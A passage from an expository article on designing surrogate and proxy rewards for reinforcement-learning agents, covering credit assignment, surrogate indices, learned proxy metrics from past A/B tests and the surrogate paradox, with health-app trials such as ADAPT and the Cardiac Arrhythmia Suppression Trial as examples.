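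Many redistribution methods also assume that the outcome is a sum of separate contributions from each decision. *Interpretable reward redistribution in reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) treats these contributions as unobserved rewards and learns which parts of the state and action cause them. This makes the contributions easier to inspect, but they can still be wrong if two decisions affect each other, as when an afternoon suggestion helps only people who skipped a walk in the morning.

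A prediction can also rise for reasons unrelated to the latest action. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) try to separate skill from luck by asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Their method replays a run with some actions replaced by ones a baseline policy might have chosen. Wherever the replay reaches the same situation with the same action, it reuses the original result, so much of the luck cancels out of the comparison.

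In a game of two moves, a coin toss decides each move. The first move is either a lottery, which immediately pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, or a test of skill, which pays 1 only if the second move is correct. In one game, the tosses select the test and then the correct move, so the player receives 1. Repeating only the second toss would lower the expected payoff to 0.5. Repeating only the first would lower it to 0.75, and repeating both would lower it to 0.5.

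Each move's credit is its average effect over the two orders in which one could swap them, a rule known as the Shapley value. The second move gets 0.375, the average of 0.5 and 0.25, and the first gets 0.125, the average of 0.25 and 0. Together they get 0.5, the difference between winning and the expected payoff of random play. If the player had chosen the lottery, the second move would have got zero.

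Li and colleagues prove that, on average, exact credits push the policy in the same direction as the real outcome would, and so lead to the same best policy. The guarantee weakens when the method uses a learned value function to avoid replaying each run to the end. The bias in each credit can then be as large as

$$\frac{2\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda} \times \text{the largest error in the value function}$$

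where λ runs from 0, for relying on the value function after one step, to 1, for full replays. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the limit is about 1.8 times the largest error. It falls to zero only with full replays or a perfect value function.

In a 100-step version of the skill-and-luck game, several older methods matched or beat the new one when rewards had no added noise. With noise three times the size of the reward, the new method beat all of them, including RUDDER. In a second game, the agent had to make up to 25 correct moves in a row while resisting smaller immediate rewards, and the performance of every other method had collapsed by 15 moves. However, the new method made 16 replays for each real run in that game, so it did not beat the others on total computation. It also needed a replay memory that favoured the important parts of each run.

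A health app can't replay a patient's week with one message removed, so it would have to run the replays in a fitted model of the patient. The guarantee would then hold only for the simulated patient.

### Using the graph to choose what the agent knows

Designers can also use a causal graph without changing the reward. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2025) use one to choose the agent's state in *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times*. They were preparing a version of HeartSteps that decides five times a day whether to suggest some activity, but measures the user's commitment to being active only once, at the end of the day. They call the five decisions and their shared reward a bag.

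Afternoon decisions depend on what happened in the morning, so the agent needs to store some of the day's history. If it stored everything, it would have too many weights to learn. Gao and colleagues look for a summary of the past that, together with the current action, makes the rest of the history irrelevant to all future rewards. In their graph, the summary consists of the previous day's commitment and engagement, the current context, and the mediators observed so far that day, such as the number of steps in the half hour after each suggestion. The agent doesn't need to store which suggestions it sent, because the mediators block every path from those suggestions to the reward.

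Their main theorem is that no other state that makes the problem Markov, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action, allows a better policy than the smallest such summary. The summary is strictly better if the best action differs between situations that the other state treats as the same.

For example, suppose half of users take a walk after a morning suggestion. An afternoon suggestion lowers commitment by 0.2 for those who walked and raises it by 0.3 for those who didn't. An agent that sees the step count sends the afternoon suggestion only to users who didn't walk, for an average gain of 0.15. An agent that remembers only that it sent a morning suggestion sends the afternoon one to everyone, for an average gain of 0.05.

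Gao and colleagues tested the idea on 42 simulated users over 252 days. In six of seven settings, their algorithm beat the alternatives, including a bandit that maximised the number of steps and an agent that treated each day as a separate problem. The exception was a setting where suggestions had strong benefits. Sending them nearly all the time was close to the best policy there, and simpler methods also learned to do so.

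Three of the settings added arrows that were missing from the graph, including one directly from the suggestions to the reward, and the algorithm still did best. This is partly because it learns from the real reward, so a wrong graph can leave out useful information but can't change the algorithm's objective. The test was also fairly easy, because HeartSteps had not recorded one of the mediators. The agent therefore had to keep the earlier suggestions in its state anyway, and that state remained adequate with the extra arrows. A graph that led the designers to drop a variable the agent needed would have done more harm.

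### The ADAPT activity trial

Liu and colleagues combine these methods in their design for ADAPT, a trial for people in cardiac rehabilitation (unrelated to the transplant trial ADAPTS-HCT). They plan to enrol 150 patients for about 36 weeks each. In the trial's two-by-two design, half of the patients get the ADAPT programme and half get a separate component on motivation. About 75 patients will therefore each have their own agent, which decides every morning and afternoon from Monday to Saturday whether to suggest some activity. Each agent makes 12 decisions a week and 432 in all.

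The true objective is the sum of 36 weekly scores for how the patient feels about being active, each the average of 12 questionnaire items rated from 1 to 7. From the third week, the app asks for the full questionnaire only half the time and otherwise uses a three-item version, and some patients will skip both. The agent therefore learns from an estimate that equals the real score only in weeks with a full questionnaire.

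The causal graph has two routes from a suggestion to the score:

- **Benefit:** a suggestion leads to more steps over the next four hours and makes the patient expect to enjoy activity more, which raises the score at the end of that week.
- **Burden:** too many suggestions make the patient open the app less, wear the activity tracker less and skip daily surveys. The app then seems less useful the following week, which weakens the benefit route and lowers the score a week after that.

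The team estimates the app's perceived usefulness each week with a formula fitted to an earlier trial. The largest weight, 0.905, is on the share of daily surveys completed. The patient's own ratings of the app got a weight of zero because the other signals already contained that information.

This estimate, ê, is also the potential. The shaped reward for a week is

$$R_{w+1} = \hat b_{w+1} + \gamma\,\hat e_{w+1} - \hat e_w$$

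where b̂ is the estimated score. With γ = 0.9, a fall in perceived usefulness from 2.2 to 1.8 lowers the reward by 0.36 in the week it happens, before it has had time to affect the score.

The redistribution has two stages. The first divides each day's mediators between the morning and afternoon suggestions, since a single survey answer may reflect both. The second gives each decision a predicted reward based on its state and mediators. It chooses the weights so that the 12 predictions in a week add up as closely as possible to that week's shaped reward:

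$$\min_{\eta} \sum_{w} \Big[ \sum_{k=1}^{12} \chi_{w,k}^{\top}\eta - R_{w+1} \Big]^2 + \text{a penalty for straying from the prior}$$

Here χ is the list of features for one decision and η is their weights.

### What worked in simulation

Liu and colleagues compared five versions of the learner in a simulator fitted to 28 participants in the earlier trial. They left out another 15 who had finished that trial, eight because they had too little data and seven because their scores were so high that the app could hardly improve them. They ran 200 simulated trials of 75 patients in each of three settings, with standardised treatment effects of 0.275, 0.479 and 0.813.

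| Version | Result over 36 weeks |
|---|---|
| Standard learner, γ = 0.9 | No detectable difference from sending at random half the time |
| Standard learner, γ = 0.5 | Worse than γ = 0.9 |
| Separate value function for the start of each week | No better than the standard learner, and slightly worse when effects were weak |
| Shaping alone | No detectable difference from sending at random |
| Shaping with redistribution | Better than random, by a little in the two weaker settings and clearly at 0.813 |

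The standard learner matched random sending because it hardly learned anything. Its probability of sending a suggestion stayed close to 0.5, morning and afternoon, for the whole trial. It had to fit the 27 weights of its Q-function from only one outcome a week.

The version with redistribution moved some suggestions from the afternoon to the morning. In the two stronger settings, its average probability of sending one rose to about 0.53 in the morning and fell to about 0.47 in the afternoon. The changes were larger for some patients. For one simulated patient, a suggestion raised expected enjoyment by 0.047 in the morning and only 0.007 in the afternoon, and by the end the agent was sending about 71% of the possible morning suggestions.

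The failure of shaping alone is not very surprising. Shaping subtracts the potential from the Q-function, and the potential here, perceived usefulness, is already a variable in the linear formula for Q. The subtraction therefore lowers the weight on perceived usefulness by one, and this weight is the same whether or not the agent sends a suggestion. Apart from a small mismatch in timing on Mondays, shaping does little more than change the starting value of that weight. The result might have been different with a potential that was not already in the formula, or with a learner that used a less flexible formula.

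The discount factor made more difference than shaping did, and the invariance theorem doesn't cover changes to it. With γ = 0.5, all later scores together count as much as the next one, while with γ = 0.9 they count nine times as much. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower value's poor result to its mismatch with the 36-week goal. Even 0.9 is a compromise, since the true objective weights every week equally. Shaping with γ = 0.9 preserves the best policy for the discounted problem, which may differ slightly from the best policy for the trial.

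### The price of policy invariance

Shaping cannot remove noise from the outcome. From any given state, the shaped return is the ordinary return minus a fixed number, so the two have the same variance. Shaping can still help an agent that learns from its own estimates of later values, or one that needs guidance on where to explore. But it can't come close to the twelvefold saving in the earlier mediator example, which depended on the surrogacy assumption.

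The only version that beat sending suggestions at random also gave up the guarantee of keeping the true objective. Liu and colleagues call it "return-invariant shaping with redistribution". The shaping is invariant, at least for a run that never ends, but the redistribution is not, because the 12 fitted rewards add up to the real one only approximately and the formula does not add back the difference. Within a week, a suggestion also affects its own fitted reward only through the mediators. In effect, this agent learns from a surrogate reward much like the one in ADAPTS-HCT, although its weights come from an earlier trial and the patient's own weekly scores.

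The comparison doesn't quite show that invariance is worthless in a short trial. For the simulations, the team reset the prior for every learner's Q-function to zero and made it much vaguer, but the second stage of the redistribution kept its prior from the earlier trial. The winning version therefore started with information that the standard learner lacked about how mediators relate to the weekly score, which may explain some of its advantage. The team also didn't test redistribution without shaping, so shaping may have contributed nothing.

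Two more simulations would help settle the question. One would give the standard learner its full prior from the earlier trial. The other would add each week's leftover error to the reward for Saturday afternoon, which would restore the guarantee but make the reward noisier. If the second version fell back to the level of random sending, the drop would directly measure how much performance is lost by enforcing invariance at this scale. With 432 decisions per patient and no data shared between patients during the trial, that loss may well be nearly all of the gain. An app that pooled data from thousands of users could tolerate the extra noise much more easily.

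Liu and colleagues have chosen shaping with redistribution and a discount factor of 0.9 for the real trial. They say it is scheduled to begin in the autumn of 2026, so the first patients are unlikely to finish their 36 weeks before the middle of 2027. The trial will compare patients who have the ADAPT programme with patients who don't, so it can test whether the programme helps people enjoy being active. Because every agent in the trial will use the same reward, the results won't show whether redistribution was a better choice than the plain weekly score.

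## Learning the proxy from past experiments

Liu and colleagues had one earlier trial to learn from when they designed their reward. An organisation that has run hundreds of experiments can see which early changes accompanied better long-term results and use this to set the weights of a surrogate reward. It then depends less on experts to draw the causal graph's arrows and guess their strength.

Large online companies are in the best position to do this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, estimates that a platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs at least 10,000 A/B tests a year. These experiments randomly assign users to different versions of a product. A typical test lasts three days to three months, but the companies care about results over a quarter or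 a year, so they judge most tests by a proxy, an early measure or weighted mix of measures that stands in for the later result.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build a proxy from two datasets. One is an experiment that is too recent to have long-term outcomes. The other covers people whose short-term and long-term outcomes are both on record, but it doesn't show who received the treatment. The method has three steps:

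1. In the older dataset, fit a regression that predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term outcomes and background characteristics.
2. Use the regression to predict the long-term outcome of each person in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average prediction in the treatment group with the average in the control group.

In the simplest linear case, the estimated long-term effect is

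$$\hat\tau = \sum_j \hat\gamma_j\,(\bar S_{j,\text{treated}} - \bar S_{j,\text{control}})$$

where the S̄ are average short-term outcomes and the γ̂ are the regression weights. For example, suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 2 points and reading scores by 1. If each maths point predicts a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of finishing school, and each reading point predicts 0.7, the estimated effect is 1.5 percentage points.

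The estimate is unbiased under three assumptions. The experiment must assign treatment at random, at least among people with the same recorded characteristics. The surrogacy assumption must hold for the short-term outcomes taken together. People with the same short-term outcomes and characteristics must also have the same average long-term outcome in both datasets, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. The two datasets can't show whether surrogacy holds, because no one's record contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

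Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a trial randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set the long-term results aside and tried to predict them from the early ones, using a regression fitted to data on 13,725 people in three other places. The measured effect was a rise of 6.4 percentage points in average quarterly employment over the nine years, with a standard error of 1.2.

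| Quarters of early data | Estimate if the early effect simply lasted | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the estimate at six quarters nearly doubles if we assume that the effect lasted. The index comes much closer. Its standard error at six quarters is 0.6 points, half that of the direct estimate.

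The first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average, so about 2.0 of the 6.1 points are measured rather than predicted. For the other 30 quarters, the index implies an average effect of about 5.0 points, which is still impressively close to the true figure of about 5.3.

Athey and colleagues also used the full data to test the assumptions. Surrogacy passed the test at six quarters, but comparability failed: employment over the nine years was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early record. This failure did little harm to the estimate, probably because a gap that is the same for treated and untreated people cancels when the method compares them. The estimate depends much more on surrogacy. Without that assumption, the six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

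Researchers running a new study would not know that six quarters were enough and that one was far too few. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier trials, for later researchers to choose from. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the index for cases where an unrecorded cause affects both the early and the late outcomes.

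### Comparing people and comparing experiments

The weights in a surrogate index usually come from comparing people. But a designer needs to know how the outcome changes when a product change moves the early measure, and that effect can go in the opposite direction from the one the comparison suggests. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) give the example of clicks and purchases in a Netflix paper, *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*. People who click more may also buy more, but making links more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

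Suppose that on a news app, readers who click once more a week than others are active on 0.5 more days a month half a year later. The company has also run five long experiments, with these invented results:

| Change tested | Effect on clicks per week | Predicted effect on active days, from comparing readers | True effect on active days per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational headlines | +1.0 | +0.50 | −0.35 |
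| Larger pictures | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| New colours | 0 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Fewer misleading headlines | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| Summaries under headlines | −1.0 | −0.50 | +0.30 |

The slope across readers is +0.5, and the slope of a line fitted to the five experiments is −0.3. Both can be correct. Readers who click once more may be more interested in the news, which adds 0.8 active days, while the click itself leads to a disappointing article and subtracts 0.3. Comparing readers adds the two effects together. Random assignment puts equally interested readers in both groups, so the experiments measure only the effect of the click. An agent rewarded +0.5 per click would choose sensational headlines, the worst of the five changes.

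Sigerson and colleagues describe real cases of both problems. In a 21-month experiment on the number of adverts at Pandora, a music service, estimates from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was higher than in a comparison group after three months.

However, most participants in the workshop thought such reversals were rare. At Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months of data in 95% of 200 tests. Participants also found that it was often hard to find a better proxy than the short-run version of the outcome, such as this week's activity when the outcome is activity in six months. A learned proxy is more useful when the outcome has no short-run version, for instance because it is a rare event like booking a holiday.

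The slope across experiments also depends on an assumption, because a change may affect the outcome without moving the proxy. Bibaut and colleagues show that the slope still gives the proxy's own effect on the outcome if these direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the proxy across experiments. This assumption is weaker than surrogacy, which allows no direct effects. But a prediction for a new change will still miss any direct effect of that change.

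### Noise that looks like a relationship

In practice, nobody sees the true effects in such a table. If keener readers happen to land in the treatment group, the measured effects on clicks and on active days will both be too high. These shared errors pull the slope across experiments towards the slope across people. For experiments with n users each, split equally between two groups, Bibaut and colleagues write the expected covariance of the measured effects as

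$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat\Sigma = \Lambda + \frac{4}{n}\,\Omega$$

where Λ is the covariance of the true effects across experiments and Ω is the covariance of the measures across people.

In the news example, the true effects on clicks have a variance of 0.5 and a covariance with the effects on active days of −0.15. Suppose clicks have a variance of 25 across readers and a covariance with active days of 12.5. With 100 users per experiment, the fitted slope tends towards (−0.15 + 0.5) / (0.5 + 1.0) = +0.23, which has the wrong sign. With 10,000 users it tends towards −0.28, close to the true −0.3. Running more experiments of 100 users would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its sign. Real product changes have much smaller effects, so the problem can remain in very large tests. If the effects here were a hundredth of the size, experiments with a million users would give the same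 wrong slope as those with 100 users do now.

Companies have several remedies:

- **Subtract the noise.** A company can estimate Ω accurately from its whole user base and take 4Ω/n away from the measured covariance.
- **Split each experiment.** Analysts can measure the effect on the proxy in one random half of the users and the effect on the outcome in the other half. The two errors are then independent.
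- **Use only the strongest experiments.** Large effects stand out from the noise, but they may follow a different pattern from small ones.

Bibaut and colleagues tested the first remedy on 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each experiment to one million users, the uncorrected slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Subtracting the noise reduced the median bias in the covariance by about 63%. They measured this bias against a corrected estimate from the full experiments. The test therefore shows that the method gives consistent answers at different sample sizes, but it can't rule out an error that the corrected estimates share. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) also uses many weak experiments to build an index, without assuming the relationship is linear.

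### The best proxy depends on the size of the test

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, start from the decision a company has to make. It will see a noisy measured effect on the proxy, and it wants this to track the true effect on the long-term outcome. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between the two:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{correlation of the true effects}}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\text{noise variance in the new test}}{\text{variance of true effects on the proxy}}}}$$

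Suppose the true effects on metric A have a correlation of 0.9 with the long-term effects, but in a test with a million users, A's noise variance is eight times the variance of its true effects. Metric B's true effects have a correlation of only 0.5 with the long-term effects, but its noise variance is a quarter of the variance of its true effects.

| | Quality with 1 million users | Quality with 100 million users |
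|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Metric B | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The company should use B for the small test and A for the large one, or a mix of the two with weights that depend on the size of the test. Tripuraneni and colleagues find the best mix with the same mathematics that investors use to balance return against risk. Combining two proxies that move together helps little, just as holding two similar shares does. They estimate the correlations between the true effects by fitting a model that separates these effects from the noise in past tests.

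They fitted the method to some of 307 tests of a recommendation system and scored it on the others. The score rises when the proxy and the long-term metric are both significant in the same direction, and falls when they are significant in opposite directions. The new proxy scored 0.67 and a mix with fixed weights scored 0.61, and both were significant in about 18% of tests. The best single metric also scored 0.61, but it was significant in only 6% of tests. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining metrics, and adjusting the weights to the size of the test added a little more.

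Netflix has used learned proxies for real decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) uses 123 past tests to estimate how much the long-term metric would have gained under different launch rules. The results favoured a new proxy, which Netflix adopted and computed for 257 tests. In later research, *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) studies how to combine proxies with a noisy measurement of the long-term metric, and *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a collaboration with the delivery company DoorDash, studies how to infer long-term effects from a collection of experiments.

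### From a forecast to an online learner

These proxies help people decide whether to launch a change. An agent that learns as it goes can use the same kind of forecast to choose its next action.

*Impatient Bandits* studies how Spotify can recommend podcasts that listeners will keep returning to. The outcome it uses is the number of days on which someone listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. An agent that waits for this number learns nothing about a new show for two months. But after ten days, the app has already recorded ten of the 60 daily values that make up the outcome.

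The agent keeps a belief about the average listener's activity on each of the 60 days, separately for every show. Before anyone has heard a show, the belief is a normal distribution fitted to earlier shows:

$$\theta_{\text{show}} \sim N(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad Y_{\text{listener}} \mid \theta_{\text{show}} \sim N(\theta_{\text{show}}, V)$$

Here θ is the show's 60 daily averages and Y is one listener's record. Σ describes how the averages vary from show to show, and V describes how records vary among listeners to the same show. The model separates differences between shows from differences between listeners, much as Bibaut and colleagues do with experiments.

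As each day's data arrive, the agent updates its belief about all 60 days. Suppose a show's average over the first ten days has a correlation of 0.9 with its average 60-day total. If a new show starts one standard deviation above average, and enough people have tried it to measure this accurately, the agent predicts that it will finish 0.9 standard deviations above average. The variance of the agent's belief about the total falls to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of its original value before anyone has completed the 60 days. To choose a show, the agent draws a random total from its belief about each one and recommends the show with the highest draw, so it keeps trying shows whose totals are still uncertain.

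The paper proves that early signals lower the bound on the agent's regret, which is proportional to the standard deviation that remains after the agent sees them. In this example, the bound is √0.19, or about 44%, of the bound for an agent that waits.

The team tested the agent on 200 shows, with data from real listeners. It did almost as well as a hypothetical agent that saw all 60 days at once. An agent that waited for the full outcome did much worse until day 60. Another agent, rewarded only if listeners came back on the second day, made serious mistakes throughout. In a second simulation, a new show replaced an old one every day, and the agent that used all the early signals had less than half the regret of either alternative.

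The record of past shows was essential. When the team replaced the belief fitted to that record with an uninformative one, the agent did about as badly as the one that waited for the final outcome. The daily signals are useful only if something connects them to that outcome, and here the connection came from millions of past listening records.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. The old system estimated how well a show kept its listeners using only people who had discovered it at least 60 days earlier, and it gave new shows a default value, while the new system used the early signals. The paper reports substantial improvements, and Spotify adopted the method for podcast recommendations. The tested version ranked shows by their forecasts and did not deliberately explore, so the result supports the forecasting more than the bandit algorithm.

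*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) uses a surrogate index to decide which subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. The index predicts long-term revenue from the first months of payments and reading. The researchers later compared its predictions with the actual revenue over 18 months. With more than one month of data, the index's estimate of the discounts' effect was indistinguishable from the true effect. A policy based on the index beat the newspaper's existing policy, while policies based directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably do so. The index-based policy also performed about as well as one learned from the 18-month revenue itself, but Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little statistical power.

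Both agents face an easier problem than the one in the transplant trial. Spotify's model treats each recommendation as a separate case with its own listener and its own 60-day record. In ADAPTS-HCT, hundreds of decisions affect the same family, and their effects overlap. *Impatient Bandits* handles a delayed outcome but doesn't identify which of many earlier decisions caused it.

### What a small trial lacks

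A learned proxy needs many past experiments similar to the new one. Sigerson and colleagues note that designers who rely only on experiments need at least as many long experiments as the proxy has measures, and many online companies have too few. A proxy learned from tests of notifications may also mislead in tests of ranking. Companies tend to stop harmful experiments early, so their records contain few long-term results of bad changes, and a proxy learned from those records may not penalize an agent for trying such a change.

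Learning a proxy this way is much harder for a clinical team. To learn the care-partner agent's weights on distress and burden, ADAPTS-HCT's designers would need at least two past interventions that changed the two in different proportions, and many more to overcome the noise.

Past experiments may also have tested shorter treatments than the agent will apply. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that earlier work often used surrogates to predict the long-term effects of short treatments, such as job training. If an app sends messages for months, measures from the first week can't reflect users' fatigue from later messages.

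An expert graph is available before the first experiment. Designers can use it to decide which measures to collect and to identify the likely direction of each effect, and it can help them judge which past trials are similar enough to learn from. Even with the graph, though, a weight estimated by comparing people can differ from one estimated by comparing experiments. When the ADAPTS-HCT team fits the weight on distress, it mostly compares families and weeks that differ for many reasons, as a company does when it compares readers who click more with readers who click less. Experts can help by naming common causes, such as side effects, for the team to measure and include in the regression.

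Teams could also start to build the missing record by publishing how each trial's messages affected distress, burden and adherence. Later designers could then fit some of their weights to those results instead of guessing them.

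## Does the mediator carry the whole effect?

Better records would give designers more accurate weights, but a weight is useful only if its arrow is in the graph. An agent trained on mediators is not rewarded or penalized for effects that bypass them, however many families take part. Other errors in the graph can mislead the agent in other ways.

### A missing direct path

Suppose the designers' graph has only the upper of these two paths:

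- message → calmer parent → more doses
- message → fewer doses

In the earlier example, a message raises the outcome by 0.06 through the mediator. If the message also directly lowered the outcome by 0.10, perhaps by distracting the parent at pill time, its total effect would be −0.04. The surrogate reward would still rise by 0.06, so the agent would always send the message.

Sending a message breaks even when its direct harm is 0.06. If the harm were 0.05, a message would still help slightly, and the agent would be right to send it even though the surrogate reward overstated the benefit sixfold. When the agent chooses only whether to send, a missing path leads to the wrong action only if its effect opposes the mediated effect and is larger.

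With several messages to choose from, a missing benefit can also mislead the agent:

| | Effect through distress | Direct effect | True effect | Surrogate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coping message | +0.06 | 0 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Reminder to refill the pill box | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.02 |

The agent would choose the coping message and lose 0.04 each time.

An unmeasured mediator, like the one missing from the HeartSteps data that Gao and colleagues used, causes the same problem, because any effect that passes through it counts as a direct effect when fitting a reward.

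### An unmeasured common cause

Side effects may influence both the mediator and the outcome:

- side effects → distressed parent
- side effects → missed doses

Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that randomising the treatment does not remove this bias, known as confounding.

An exaggerated weight on distress matters most when the agent must trade off distress against burden. Suppose one unit of distress really lowers the outcome by 0.1 and one unit of burden lowers it by 0.2, but side effects push the fitted weight on distress to −0.3. A message that lowers distress by 0.3 and adds 0.2 to burden has a true effect of 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01. The fitted formula gives 0.09 − 0.04 = +0.05, so the agent sends it.

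A common cause can also hide a real benefit of reducing parents' distress. Conscientious parents may worry more and also manage the pills better. Distress would then look harmless, and the agent would have little incentive to reduce it.

Margueritte and colleagues measured this bias in simulations. In one scenario, the treatment changed the surrogates but not the outcome, and a common cause affected both the surrogates and the outcome. Estimates from an ordinary linear regression of the outcome on the surrogates were off by 0.55 on average, compared with a true effect of zero. In a linear scenario with a true effect of 18.54, the average error was 1.63.

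Their own method reduced these errors to 0.20 and 0.03. It learns how the outcome depends on the surrogates and the common cause together. It then simulates each person's surrogates with and without treatment, and chooses the formula whose treatment effects best match the predicted effects on the outcome. However, it needs data on the common cause, so an app that never asks about side effects couldn't use it to correct for them.

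Confounding does not always change the decision. Margueritte and colleagues also used data from a randomised trial of an early-childhood programme for premature babies, which raised IQ at age three by 6.47 points in the held-out data. They tried ten formulas based on measures from the first two years, and the average estimates ranged from 4.7 to 7.8 points, so every formula favoured the programme. This was a fairly easy case, because a test of mental development at age two is close to an early version of the outcome.

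### An arrow whose sign differs between families

Xu and colleagues assume that a good relationship has only positive effects. That may be true of most families, but it could fail in some:

- in most families: better relationship → more doses
- in some families: better relationship → fewer doses

A teenager might, for example, stop tracking the pills once a parent is happily back in charge. Suppose a good relationship adds one dose a week in 70% of families and removes one in the other 30%. Suppose also that messages to the parent raise the chance of a good rating by 10 percentage points in the larger group and by 50 in the smaller one.

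On average, messages raise the chance of a good rating by 22 points, and a good rating adds 0.4 doses. Multiplying these averages gives an estimated gain of about 0.09 doses a week. The true effect is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.08, because the messages raise ratings most in the families where a better relationship reduces doses. The estimate is wrong even though this example has no direct path and no common cause.

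If the app knew which group each family belonged to, the designers could give the two groups different weights, but without that knowledge the error is hard to correct. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* assumes that the surrogate's average error is constant for each language model, so that an algorithm can estimate the error and subtract it. If the error varied arbitrarily from query to query, the surrogates would contain no usable information about the true reward, and an algorithm that relied on them would have losses that grew in proportion to the length of the run. A health team could likewise measure and subtract a direct harm that was the same for everyone, but would find it much harder to remove one that varied between families in no known pattern.

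Even when the average effect is positive, the agent may be harming a minority. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) calculates how large that minority could be when the surrogate and the outcome are both binary. The maximum depends on how many people the treatment leaves with a worse surrogate, and on how many would have a worse outcome if their surrogate improved.

### The surrogate paradox

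Write M₁ and R₁ for the mediator and outcome if the app sends a message, and M₀ and R₀ if it doesn't. The surrogate paradox occurs when higher values of M go with higher values of R, and yet

$$\mathbb{E}[M_1] > \mathbb{E}[M_0] \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}[R_1] < \mathbb{E}[R_0]$$

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox is possible even when the link between M and R is causal and raising the surrogate improves the outcome on average, as in the example of the two groups of families. Margueritte and colleagues trace the paradox to 2007 work by Chen, Geng and Jia, who called a surrogate consistent if the signs of the two links correctly predict the sign of the treatment's effect on the outcome.

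In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed that the paradox can occur only if at least one of three conditions holds: the treatment has a direct effect that opposes the mediated one, the surrogate and the outcome share a cause, or the treatment improves the surrogate in people other than those who would benefit from a better one.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox:

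$$P(R_a > r \mid M_a = m)\ \text{ increases with } m$$

$$P(M_1 > m) \ge P(M_0 > m) \ \text{ for every } m$$

$$P(R_1 > r \mid M_1 = m) \ge P(R_0 > r \mid M_0 = m) \ \text{ for every } m$$

These conditions mean that people with a higher mediator tend to do better, the message shifts the whole distribution of the mediator upwards, and among people who end up with the same mediator, those who got a message do at least as well as those who didn't. This is enough because if we raised the mediators of people who got no message to the levels a message would produce, their outcomes would improve or stay the same. Replacing those outcomes with the ones that people with a message have at each level of the mediator can't make them worse either.

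The last condition is weaker than Prentice's, which requires the two sides to be equal. It allows the graph to miss a path as long as that path does no harm, so designers who are sure that the graph leaves out only benefits can trust the sign of the effect estimated with the surrogate. They still can't rely on the surrogate to choose the best of several messages, as the pill-box reminder shows.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

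Medicine's standard example of a misleading surrogate is a trial of drugs for people who had survived a heart attack. Patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppress those beats. The trial tested whether suppressing them would prevent deaths, and it randomised patients only after doctors had confirmed that a drug worked on their irregular beats.

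In 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on one of these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
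| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. An agent rewarded for suppressing irregular beats would have given the drugs to almost everyone in the trial, since nearly all of these patients would have counted as successes under that reward.

Irregular beats may be partly a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death. But if that had been the only error, the two groups would have died at about the same rate. The extra deaths mean that the drugs also did harm by some route other than the beats they suppressed. The trial did not establish the route.

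This was an unusually bad case, and a phone message is unlikely to have a hidden effect that large. But designers also expect only a small benefit from a message, and a hidden harm larger than that benefit would reverse the result.

### When the action changes only the measurement

An app observes a parent's answer to a question about distress, not the distress itself. A message may change the answer alone:

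- message → parent's answer → surrogate reward
- parent's actual distress → relationship → doses

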